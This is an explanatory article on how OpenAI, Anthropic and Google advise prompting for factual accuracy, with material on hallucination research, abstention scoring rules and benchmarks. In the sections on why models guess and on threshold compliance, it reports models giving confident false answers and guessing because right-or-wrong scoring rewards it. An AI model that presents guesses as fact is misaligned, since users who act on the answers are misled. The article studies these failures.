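# Official prompting guidance for factual accuracy: what model providers recommend and how well it works

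## What are provider prompting guides, and what do they mean by accuracy?

A prompting guide is a document in which a language model's developer explains how to write prompts, the text given to the model. OpenAI publishes such guides for its GPT models, Anthropic for Claude and Google for Gemini. Drafting and revising prompts is called prompt engineering, which Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025) defines as "the craft of structuring instructions to get better outputs from AI models." The guides also cover subjects such as tone, formatting and code, but accuracy is among their stated aims. Google's *Prompt design strategies* describes the purpose of a prompt as eliciting "accurate, high quality responses," and Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a page of the Claude documentation, is entirely about accuracy.

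A cookbook supplements the guides with worked examples, usually including code that a reader can run. The September 2026 index of OpenAI's *Cookbook* lists 48 entries, including a January 2026 recipe for building a fact checker. OpenAI invites outside contributions on the cookbook's *About* page, so a recipe may not carry the same authority as a page of the official documentation. The distinction isn't strict, though, because OpenAI also published its GPT-5 prompting guide in the cookbook.

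Company staff write the guides, largely from experience. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's current guide as of December 2026, presents its sample prompts as responses to behaviors staff have seen in the two GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* also draws on prompt tuning at Cursor, which makes a code editor. The providers tell readers to test the advice. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview*, a 2026 page, is for readers who already have a definition of success, a way to test against it, and a first draft of a prompt. Such a test is usually an eval, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which lets a team compare two prompts or models on the same questions.

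The main readers are software developers who build products on a model, such as a customer-service assistant or a tool that searches contracts. OpenAI has a separate guide for everyday users, which leaves out the technical settings that fill the developer guides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*. Some guidance is now meant for programs, such as OpenAI's package of instructions that a coding agent can use to move an application to GPT-6.2.

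### Prompting and training

A language model's behavior comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they ranked higher. A provider that wants a more truthful model can work at any of these stages. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged and affects only the replies the model produces while the prompt is part of its input.

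In a November 2025 version of its introduction to prompting, Anthropic gave practical reasons to prefer prompting to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needs powerful hardware and labeled data, can take hours or days, and risks erasing some of what the model could do before. Anyone can read a prompt, and a developer can change it and see the result almost at once. Anthropic added that prompts usually work on new model versions without changes. But OpenAI warns in *Prompt engineering*, a page whose default model is GPT-5.5, that even two snapshots of one model family can respond differently to the same prompt. It recommends that developers stay on one exact snapshot and run evals before switching. Anyone reading a guide to an older model is safer assuming that its prompts may work differently on a newer one.

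### What a developer controls

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's messages. OpenAI calls it the "developer message" and trains its models to rank these instructions above the user's. Its documentation compares the developer message, which contains the rules, to a function in a program, and the user's message to the function's input.

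The context is all the text available to the model when it answers, including instructions, documents and earlier messages. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to a "working memory," distinct from the text the model learned from in training. The maximum size of the context is called the context window and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic gives the window of Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, as one million tokens, or about 3.5 million characters of English.

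In retrieval, software uses the user's question to search a document store or the web, then adds the passages it finds to the model's context alongside the question. The model can then answer using information that was never in its training data, such as a company's internal policies or this morning's news. The quality of the answer is limited by the quality of the sources and the search.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. The model first assigns a probability to every possible next word. In Google's example, a model completing "The dog jumped over the ..." might give "fence" a probability of 0.77, "ledge" 0.12 and "blanket" 0.03. At temperature zero, the software always picks "fence"; at higher settings, it picks the less likely words more often. Google describes temperature zero as fully deterministic, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still produce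 different outputs. OpenAI has removed the temperature setting for GPT-6.2 models.

Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate text a model generates before it answers. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, lists five levels from "low" to "max," with "high" as the default for most models. OpenAI suggests "medium" as a starting point for new GPT-6.2 applications. The setting mostly trades quality against cost, but it can affect accuracy directly. Anthropic notes that its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, is more likely to skip a search or a check in long agent prompts at low effort.

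### Why models produce fluent falsehoods

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by the material the model was given. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offers an explanation of how the false ones arise. In pretraining, a model learns from a large amount of fluent text that isn't labeled true or false. It rarely makes mistakes where the text follows a pattern it can learn, such as spelling. But a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has learned how birthday sentences are written can still produce a fluent one with the wrong date.

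Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. They use the model itself as the judge, on a test set that is half valid statements and half errors, and count a statement as "judged valid" when the model assigns it more than a threshold probability. They then prove, approximately, that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging.

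The factor of two comes from the half-and-half test set. The exact version subtracts two correction terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones (a birthday question has 364 wrong answers) and when the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70% of them.

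For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the result implies a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how many facts are missing from the data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The bound applies to calibrated pretrained models, and a model can get below this rate by answering "I don't know." Later training could teach models to do this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing instead.

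Other falsehoods have different causes and need different remedies. Models can copy errors from their training text. They also miscalculate. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked in 2025 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK," it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Retrieving documents would not help with that, but reasoning does. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the letters and correctly counted one.

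A prompt can supply information that the model lacks. In Google's example, a user asks about a router whose light is blinking yellow. The model offers generic steps until the router's troubleshooting text is added to the prompt, and then it gives the instruction for that light. A prompt can also set a policy for uncertainty, such as telling the model to abstain (decline to answer) when it has no good basis for an answer. A prompt can't add knowledge to the model's weights, so if the troubleshooting text is removed, the next answer is generic again.

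The policy is also limited because it depends on something in the model separating what it has learned well from what it is making up. If the model rates a wrong answer as highly probable, an instruction to abstain when unsure will not stop it from giving that answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only "if you know," and in three attempts it produced three different wrong dates. This was one question put to one model in May 2025, so it does not establish a failure rate, but it shows that such a condition in a prompt does not guarantee that a model will abstain when it does not know.

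### True to the world or true to the source

In these guides, accuracy can mean either factuality, which is whether a statement is true, or grounding, which is whether the documents or tool results given to the model support it.

Suppose a museum's leaflet misprints the year its building opened as 1923 instead of 1932, and a visitor uploads the leaflet and asks a model for a summary. If the model writes "1923," the statement is grounded in the leaflet but false. If it instead writes "1932" because it learned the right date in training, the statement is true but ungrounded. Someone checking the summary against the leaflet would mark 1932 as the error, while a historian would mark 1923.

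Providers define hallucination differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements," which includes "1923" but not "1932." Anthropic's definition covers text that is "factually incorrect or inconsistent with the given context," so either answer would count. A claim that an instruction reduces hallucinations therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind the test counted.

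The two aims can conflict in a prompt. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* gives the example of a context stating that crabs are fictional and have never existed. Google warns that the model may fall back on its training data and contradict the context, and advises developers who want the context to take precedence to declare it the only source of truth for the session. That is the right choice for a game or a hypothetical exercise, but with the leaflet, the same instruction would make the model repeat the misprint.

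### Three scores for the same answers

Even if accuracy means only factuality, which assistant is "more accurate" depends on how a test treats abstentions. For example, assistant A might answer all 100 questions on a test, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. Assistant B might answer 70 of them, getting 55 right and 15 wrong, and abstain on the other 30.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
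| Accuracy (right answers ÷ all questions) | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% | 55 ÷ 100 = 55% |
| False-answer rate (wrong answers ÷ all questions) | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | 15 ÷ 100 = 15% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions (right answers ÷ answers given) | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% | 55 ÷ 70 = 79% |

A does better on accuracy and B on the other two measures. Which is better overall depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A has five more right answers than B but 25 more wrong ones, so if a right answer earns one point, B comes out ahead when a wrong answer loses more than a fifth of a point. That makes A the better choice for a pub quiz, where wrong guesses aren't penalized, and B the better choice for a pharmacy, where the penalty for a wrong answer is far above a fifth of a point.

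An assistant can improve the two measures that favor B by answering fewer questions. One that abstains on everything has a false-answer rate of zero, and one that answers only a single easy question correctly has 100% accuracy on attempted questions. An instruction that makes a model more cautious will often lower both accuracy and the false-answer rate, so a study that reports only one can't show whether the reduction in false answers was worth the lost accuracy.

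Real models show the same split, sometimes more sharply. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of short factual questions in which a grading model marks each answer "correct," "incorrect" or "not attempted." In its 2025 article, OpenAI compared two of its small models on this test. The older, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model scored two points higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. On the questions each model attempted, the newer one was right about 46% of the time and the older one about 24%.

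Some newer tests penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In the current version, its net score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and treats abstentions as neutral, on a scale from −100 to 100. Simply subtracting wrong answers from right ones would give A a score of 20 and B a score of 40. At launch, xAI's Grok 4 led on accuracy, while Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led on the net score with a result only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The leaders still differ by measure in late 2026. Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on accuracy, at 79%, while two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which judging by its name has just 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at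 8%, most likely because it declined a large share of the questions.

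## What do the guides recommend, and how has the advice changed?

To improve accuracy, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advise developers to give the model sources, tell it to base its claims on them, and tell it what to do when they don't contain the answer. The companies differ on details, such as where to put the documents and whether to ask for a final check. OpenAI's advice has changed most. Its rules on factual claims grew more detailed from 2022 until the guide for GPT-5.4, but its guides for GPT-5.6 and later models have no section on the subject.

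### Anthropic's seven techniques

On its *Reduce hallucinations* page, Anthropic lists three basic techniques, all of them instructions that a developer can add to a prompt:

- Give Claude permission to say "I don't know."
- For documents longer than 20,000 tokens, have Claude copy out the relevant quotes word for word before it starts the task.
- Have Claude cite a source for each claim. A developer can also have it look for a supporting quote after it has written an answer, and retract any claim that has none.

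It then lists four advanced techniques, most of which take extra calls to the model or some reading by the developer:

- Chain-of-thought verification: read a summary of Claude's reasoning when an answer looks wrong, to find the faulty step or assumption.
- Best-of-N verification: run the same prompt several times and compare the answers, because inconsistencies can be a sign of hallucination.
- Iterative refinement: give Claude its own answer back and ask it to verify or expand on what it wrote.
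- External knowledge restriction: tell Claude to use only the supplied documents and not its general knowledge.

Quoting, citing and restricting Claude to the documents all help ground its answers in them, so they would not catch the misprinted year in the museum leaflet. Letting Claude say "I don't know" and running the same prompt several times can help even without documents.

Some of this advice is old. Anthropic's *Claude is hallucinating*, written when Claude had no internet access, already recommended giving the model a "way out," asking for direct quotes and comparing two answers to the same question. Anthropic also warned that Claude was more likely to make up quotes when a document was short, under about 300 words. The current page omits this warning, but it recommends asking for quotes only when a document is longer than 20,000 tokens.

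Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, adds advice for particular kinds of work. It recommends putting long documents above the question, having Claude check information against several sources in research tasks, and having it open a file before making claims about it in coding tasks. The guide also recommends ending a prompt with a request that Claude verify its answer against stated criteria, but Anthropic tells developers to delete this request for Claude Opus 5. That model checks its own work well without being asked, and the request leads to excessive checking, which adds cost and delay.

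### OpenAI's advice from GPT-3 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *Techniques to improve reliability* (2022), a cookbook article that the company has since archived, is mostly about reasoning. In one example, a juggler has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. Asked how many blue golf balls there are, the model answered 8. When the answer began with "Let's think step by step," the model gave the correct answer, 4. OpenAI also recommended splitting a task into smaller parts, and having the model pick the best of many generated answers. It did not expect the step-by-step phrase to help much with tasks that need no reasoning, which would include most questions about a single fact.

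Most of the core advice was in place by the end of 2023. OpenAI's guide for GPT-4, released by December of that year, had six strategies: write clear instructions, provide reference text, split complex tasks, give the model time to "think," use external tools, and test changes systematically. Reference text was meant to counter invented answers. OpenAI warned that its models could make up answers with confidence, especially on obscure topics or when a user asked for citations and web addresses, and compared reference text to the notes that help a student in a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance* lists two tactics under this strategy: have the model answer from the text, and have it answer with quotes from the text. OpenAI supplied a sentence for the model to use when the text had no answer, and pointed out that software can check a quote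 by searching for it in the document.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, December 2025) has a section on hallucination risk. It covers overconfident answers to ambiguous questions and to questions that need fresh data the model can't look up. The sample prompt has the model either ask up to three clarifying questions or set out two or three interpretations, and it forbids made-up figures and references. For legal, financial and other high-risk answers, the guide adds a self-check in which the model rereads its draft for unstated assumptions, unsupported numbers and words such as "always." The guide also recommends that a model filling in a form from a document leave missing fields empty instead of guessing.

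OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* has the most detailed rules about sources. Its sample prompts allow the model to cite only sources it retrieved during the current task, and require it to attach each citation to the claim it supports. The model must also point out conflicts between sources and label its own inferences. If a search finds nothing, the model must try at least one or two other approaches before reporting that there are no results. OpenAI offers these rules as separate blocks of text and advises developers to start with the smallest prompt that passes their evals and add a block only when it fixes a measured failure.

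With GPT-5.5, OpenAI shifted its emphasis to shorter prompts. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against carrying over every instruction from an older prompt, because earlier models needed more help to stay on track and the same level of detail can now add noise or make answers mechanical. It recommends keeping words such as "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions. The guide still has a section on grounding and citations, and it introduces the retrieval budget, a rule for when to stop searching. In the sample, the model starts with one broad search and searches again only for a listed reason, such as a missing date or an important claim that would otherwise lack support. For slides and marketing copy, the guide recommends that prompts separate claims that need a source from creative wording, and call for placeholders where there is no source.

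OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, *Using GPT-6* and guide to GPT-6.2 have no section on factual accuracy, but they still include some related advice. A GPT-5.6 sample prompt for short answers tells the model to keep the evidence behind its conclusion and any important caveat. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI recommends asking the model to verify its work before it stops, but the check is meant to ensure that the task is finished. One GPT-6 sample prompt tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings or disclaimers about hypothetical risks. OpenAI wrote it for agents that stop too often to ask for approval, and a developer who copied it into a medical or legal assistant might suppress caveats that users need.

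OpenAI doesn't explain the omission. The GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 guides concentrate on behavior that staff noticed in the new models, so accuracy may be missing because the models improved, or just because it didn't need a new prompt. OpenAI hasn't necessarily withdrawn the GPT-5.4 rules, but the newer guides don't address whether those rules still help.

Anthropic has been shortening prompts too. According to its July 2026 blog post *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company removed more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its more advanced models. But Anthropic's current documentation still has a page on hallucinations, unlike OpenAI's newest model guides.

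### Google's general and Gemini 3 guides

Google's general guide, *Prompt design strategies*, has little advice about false statements. Its most relevant recommendations are to put the necessary information in the prompt, break complex jobs into a chain of smaller prompts, and always include examples. Under "Things to avoid," Google tells readers not to rely on models to generate factual information and to be careful with math and logic problems, even though it promises accurate responses in the guide's first sentence.

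Google may have dropped this warning. The English version of the guide that contains it seems to date from about 2025, judging by a sample question about selling DVDs that year. Google appears to have revised the guide since, because a Japanese version recommends a separate feature, not mentioned in the English version, for producing complex structured data. It is therefore safer to treat the warning as past advice than as Google's current position.

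In its Gemini 3 guide, Google warns that the model may give a plausible but wrong answer when it lacks information about something obscure, or when a user asks for something it can't do, such as opening a live web page. Google recommends "split-step verification," in which the prompt tells the model to first confirm that it has the information or ability, and to answer only if it can confirm this. For obscure facts, this relies on the model recognizing what it doesn't know, which DeepSeek-V3 failed to do with Kalai's birthday.

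Google also notes that Gemini 3 sometimes stops looking through a long source after the first relevant match. It suggests putting the question after the documents and asking for an answer based on all of them.

Google's Gemini 3 guide gives inconsistent advice about inference. It advises against the bare instruction "do not infer," because the model may apply it too broadly and fail at simple arithmetic or at combining facts from different parts of a document. It recommends telling the model to make deductions from the supplied text and not to use outside information. But the guide's sample prompt for a "strictly grounded assistant" includes an instruction not to assume or infer anything from the supplied facts. If a developer used that prompt in a tool for reading financial reports, the model could refuse to calculate profit from the revenue and costs in a report.

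### The techniques compared

The table shows which models' guides include each technique. Only the GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 entries have a known date; the Claude entries reflect Anthropic's documentation in late 2026. A dash means the company's guides discussed here don't include the technique, though its other documentation may. The table leaves out other developers, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere, Meta and xAI, so it doesn't measure how common a technique is across the industry.

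| Technique | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model say it has no answer | GPT-4 (2023), GPT-5.4 | Current Claude models | Gemini 3 |
| Use only supplied documents or tool results | GPT-4 (2023), GPT-5.4 | Current Claude models | Gemini 3 |
| Copy out quotes before answering | – | Current Claude models, for long documents | – |
| Cite sources for claims | GPT-4 (2023), GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | Current Claude models | – |
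| Confirm that the information is available before answering | GPT-5.4 | – | Gemini 3 |
| Check the draft before finishing | GPT-5.2 (2025), GPT-5.4 | Current Claude models except Opus 5 | – |
| Generate several answers and compare them | GPT-3 (2022) | Current Claude models | – |
| Ask for reasoning before the answer | GPT-3 (2022), GPT-4 (2023), GPT-5.4 with reasoning off | Current Claude models with thinking off | – |
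| Set a rule for when to stop searching | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | – | – |

All three companies recommend the first two techniques. OpenAI and Anthropic now recommend asking for step-by-step reasoning only as a fallback, because their newer models can reason before answering without being told to.

### Where the guides disagree

The guides disagree most clearly about temperature. On a help page about its API, OpenAI recommends a temperature of 0 for most factual uses, such as extracting data. Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 at 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause repetitive loops or worse performance, particularly on math and reasoning. OpenAI's advice also doesn't fit its own recent models, since GPT-6 models accept a temperature only with reasoning turned off and GPT-6.2 models don't accept one at all.

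The companies also order the parts of a prompt differently. Anthropic recommends putting long documents near the top, above the instructions, examples and question. OpenAI suggests putting context near the end of the developer message, after the instructions and examples, at least partly because the context may change between requests and keeping the unchanging text first makes requests cheaper. The user's message normally follows the developer's, so the question comes after the documents in both arrangements, but the instructions come after the documents in Anthropic's and before them in OpenAI's.

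The providers also differ on how strongly to word a prohibition. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rules include a capitalized order not to guess when necessary context is missing. Google considers "do not guess" too blunt for Gemini 3, for the same reason as "do not infer." Anthropic advises toning down phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST" in instructions about tools, because such phrases may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use the tools too often. Yet its sample prompt for reducing hallucinations about code uses "never" and a capitalized "MUST."

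OpenAI's guides differ on how long a model should keep searching. The GPT-5.4 research prompt has the model stop only when more searching is unlikely to change the conclusion. The GPT-5.5 prompt, which is for ordinary questions, has it stop as soon as the results support an answer to the main question. A product that handles both research and ordinary questions may need both rules.

The guides also differ on how the model should handle an unclear request. Singh and Okcular tell the model to ask questions in one sample prompt, but in another, for web research, they tell it to cover every plausible meaning without asking any. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggests that the model make a reasonable, reversible assumption, state it and carry on. That works for a draft the user can correct, but it is riskier when the user will act on the answer without noticing the assumption.

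### What evidence the guides offer

OpenAI's 2022 article offers the best evidence of any of these guides, taken from published research. It cites a paper by Takeshi Kojima and colleagues in which the step-by-step phrase raised accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems from 18% to 79%. In work by Jason Wei, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google, prompts with a few worked examples of reasoning raised the share of grade-school math problems solved from 18% to 57%. Both effects are large, but they were measured on early models and math problems, so they are weak evidence of whether a prompt stops a current model from making up facts such as a person's birthday.

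Later guides rely more on examples and experience. In the GPT-4 guide, OpenAI shows a model approving a student's calculation that uses 100x where the correct term is 10x. The model catches the mistake when the prompt tells it to solve the problem itself first. One example shows that a prompt can work, but not how often. Singh and Okcular base their recommendations on "internal testing and customer feedback" and report that small changes often bring large gains in correctness, but they give no figure and describe no test. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 patterns as "observed defaults, not guarantees." It publishes numbers for GPT-5.6, but they come from coding agents with shorter system prompts and don't measure factual accuracy.

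Anthropic makes the strongest claim, that permission to admit uncertainty can "drastically reduce false information," but it doesn't give a figure, name a model or report how many correct answers were lost. The number of lost answers matters because a model can lower its false-answer rate just by answering fewer questions. Anthropic also writes that a self-check catches errors "reliably," again without a rate. It does give a figure for a different instruction in the same guide, reporting that prompting Claude to use several tools at once can raise the success rate to about 100%.

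Elsewhere Anthropic is more cautious. On its older page, it encouraged developers to test whether comparing several answers worked on their own examples, since success would vary by task. In the current guide, Anthropic tells readers that if the description of a technique names a model, they should treat the technique as measured on that model and test it before using it on another. This implies that Anthropic has run tests, but it hasn't published the results, so readers can't judge them.

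Google illustrates its Gemini 3 advice with sample prompts but reports no measurements. Most of its warnings describe what the model "may" do, so a reader can't tell whether a failure is common or rare.

The advice could still be right despite the missing numbers. Company staff see far more of their models' failures than outsiders do, and they have good reason to pass on fixes that work. The three companies' agreement on some techniques is also mildly encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than three independent tests would be, because the companies read the same research and each other's documentation.

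## Does permission to say "I don't know" reduce false answers?

Telling models to abstain when unsure usually reduces false answers, because they abstain more often. But many tests measure only this reduction. In tests that also count right answers, models often withhold some of those too, sometimes a great many. Telling a model how confident it must be before it answers should limit this loss in theory, but in one experiment such a rule had little effect until researchers reworded it.

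### What the prompts tell the model

Anthropic's sample prompt has Claude review a report on a possible company takeover. Claude should reply, "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this," if it is unsure about something or the report lacks necessary information. Claude can check for missing information by reading the report, but noticing that it is unsure depends on how well it can judge its own answers.

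The GPT-5.2 block by Singh and Okcular, labeled "uncertainty_and_ambiguity," doesn't tell the model to say it doesn't know. It includes the rule "Never fabricate exact figures, line numbers, or external references when you are uncertain." If prices, policies or other facts may have changed and the model has no tool to check them, it should answer in general terms and say the details may be out of date. When unsure, it should prefer phrases like "Based on the provided context" to absolute claims. These rules mostly produce hedged answers, which a user may still act on.

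OpenAI's GPT-5.4 prompt block "missing_context_gating" begins, "If required context is missing, do NOT guess." The model should look up the missing information if possible, and otherwise ask the user a minimal question. If it must proceed without the information, it should label its assumptions and choose a reversible action. The option to decline is in a separate block on grounding, which tells the model to narrow its answer or say that it can't support a claim.

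Google's split-step verification has the model check whether it can do a task before it answers. In Google's example, a user wants a summary of the day's headlines from *The New York Times*. The prompt tells Gemini 3 to verify "with high confidence" that it can open the newspaper's home page, and adds, "If you cannot verify, state 'No Info' and STOP." This kind of check is easier for web access than for obscure facts, because web access depends on whether the developer gave the model a browsing tool.

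### Why models guess

An instruction to abstain works against an incentive that most tests of language models create. Kalai and colleagues compare these tests to an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should always guess. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is.

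Kalai and colleagues then imagine two models: Model A, which never hallucinates and abstains whenever it is unsure, and Model B, which is similar but guesses instead of abstaining. B scores higher on any test that marks answers only right or wrong, because some of its guesses are right, so a developer who picks models by their scores will pick B. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They therefore call for the main benchmarks to change their scoring, and expect a few extra hallucination tests to make little difference while most leaderboards reward guessing.

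The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of models' guessing it explains. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) offers some supporting evidence. It tested Tülu 3, a set of open models with a published copy from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved in the first two stages, when the model learned from sample answers and then from data on which answers people prefer. It got worse after the final stage, reinforcement learning that rewards answers software can mark as correct. That fits the argument, since the final stage most resembles a right-or-wrong exam. But developers can also train against the incentive. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, for example, abstains on 52% of SimpleQA questions.

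### The confidence threshold

Some exams discourage guessing by taking off points for wrong answers, as the SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models and stating the penalty in the prompt. Their sample instruction is to answer only if more than *t* confident, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

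With that penalty, answering pays only when the chance of being right is greater than *t*. If *p* is the chance of being right, the average score from answering is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

Since 1 − *t* is positive, the average is above zero when *p* is greater than *t* and below zero when *p* is less than *t*. Abstaining scores zero, so it is the better choice whenever *p* is less than *t*.

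Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the model's answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so the average score from answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The model should abstain, even though its answer is more likely right than wrong. The table shows the same answer at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score with a 0.6 chance of being right | Better choice |
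|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Anyone copying the prompt from the original paper will need to correct the penalty for a threshold of 0.75, which the paper gives as 2 points instead of 3. A 2-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of two thirds, so a model with a 0.7 chance of being right would gain by answering, even though 0.7 is below the threshold stated in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests stated scoring rules on open models, uses the correct penalty.

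Other scoring rules give the same threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − *t* points for a right answer, subtracts *t* for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining, so the average score from answering is *p* − *t*. A developer could also avoid negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues designed the prompt for benchmarks, where they think even an arbitrary threshold is fine as long as the instructions state it. They would ideally base the penalty on real-world harm but consider that impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A developer with a single product can estimate the harm more easily. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold should be *L*/(1 + *L*). A pharmacy that sets *L* at 9 would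 use a threshold of 0.9.

### Do models keep to the threshold?

Models respond to a stated scoring rule, though not always reliably. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes a test on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When told in the prompt that abstaining would earn partial credit, all four models abstained more often.

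A model can abstain more often and still not do so at the right confidence level. Under the threshold rule, a model scores below zero at a threshold of 0.75 if fewer than 75% of the answers it gives are right, and it would score higher by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking whether a model follows the rule by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

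The wording of the rule can matter as much as the threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, telling them to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold that varied from 0% to 100%. The prompt used for GPT-4o barely worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. At a threshold of 100%, a model should abstain on almost everything, since it can rarely be certain. When Gemini 2.5 Pro paraphrased the prompt 20 ways, 13 of the versions led Gemma to abstain on more than 80% of questions at that threshold. These are older models, but a developer who moves a threshold prompt to a new model could also find that it ignores the rule, while its answers look normal.

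### Is the model's confidence accurate enough?

Even a model that follows the rule perfectly needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model's estimate is accurate. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on each of 100 questions but gets only 60 right. With a threshold of 0.75, it answers them all and scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60, while abstaining on every question would score zero.

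A developer can correct for this kind of overconfidence as long as the model is more confident when it is more likely to be right. For example, if answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 80% of the time, and those with a stated confidence of 85% are right 60% of the time, a developer who wants at least 75% of answers to be right can set the threshold at 90%. But if the model is just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, no threshold can separate them.

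Earlier research on this was mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, which found that with the right prompt, larger models gave better calibrated estimates of whether their answers were correct. They also cite later studies in which the confidence models expressed in words was of limited use or didn't carry over well to other kinds of questions. All of this work is from 2024 or earlier, so it provides little evidence about the calibration of models like GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

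A developer can also ask the model for its confidence separately. In one setup in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the model answers the question and then estimates the probability that its answer is right. The next prompt includes that probability and the threshold, and the model decides whether to give the answer or abstain. Software could compare the probability with the threshold instead, so it wouldn't matter if the model ignored the rule, but the result would still depend on how accurate the estimate was.

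### Questions that have no answer

AbstentionBench, from Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta, tests whether models notice when they can't properly answer a question. It has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others lack necessary details, are unclear or ask about events after the model's training. In one example, a dog's owner says the vet prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers made unanswerable math and science questions by taking ordinary problems and deleting everything before the final question.

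A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. Its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The definition of abstention included caveats and partial answers, so a hedged answer of the kind Singh and Okcular recommend could count.

The 20 models in the study abstained at very different rates on different datasets. They abstained on nearly all the questions in one set of "known unknowns" but on almost none of the unanswerable questions in MediQ, a medical dataset. Making the model larger hardly helped. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter model was about as good at abstaining as the 8-billion-parameter one.

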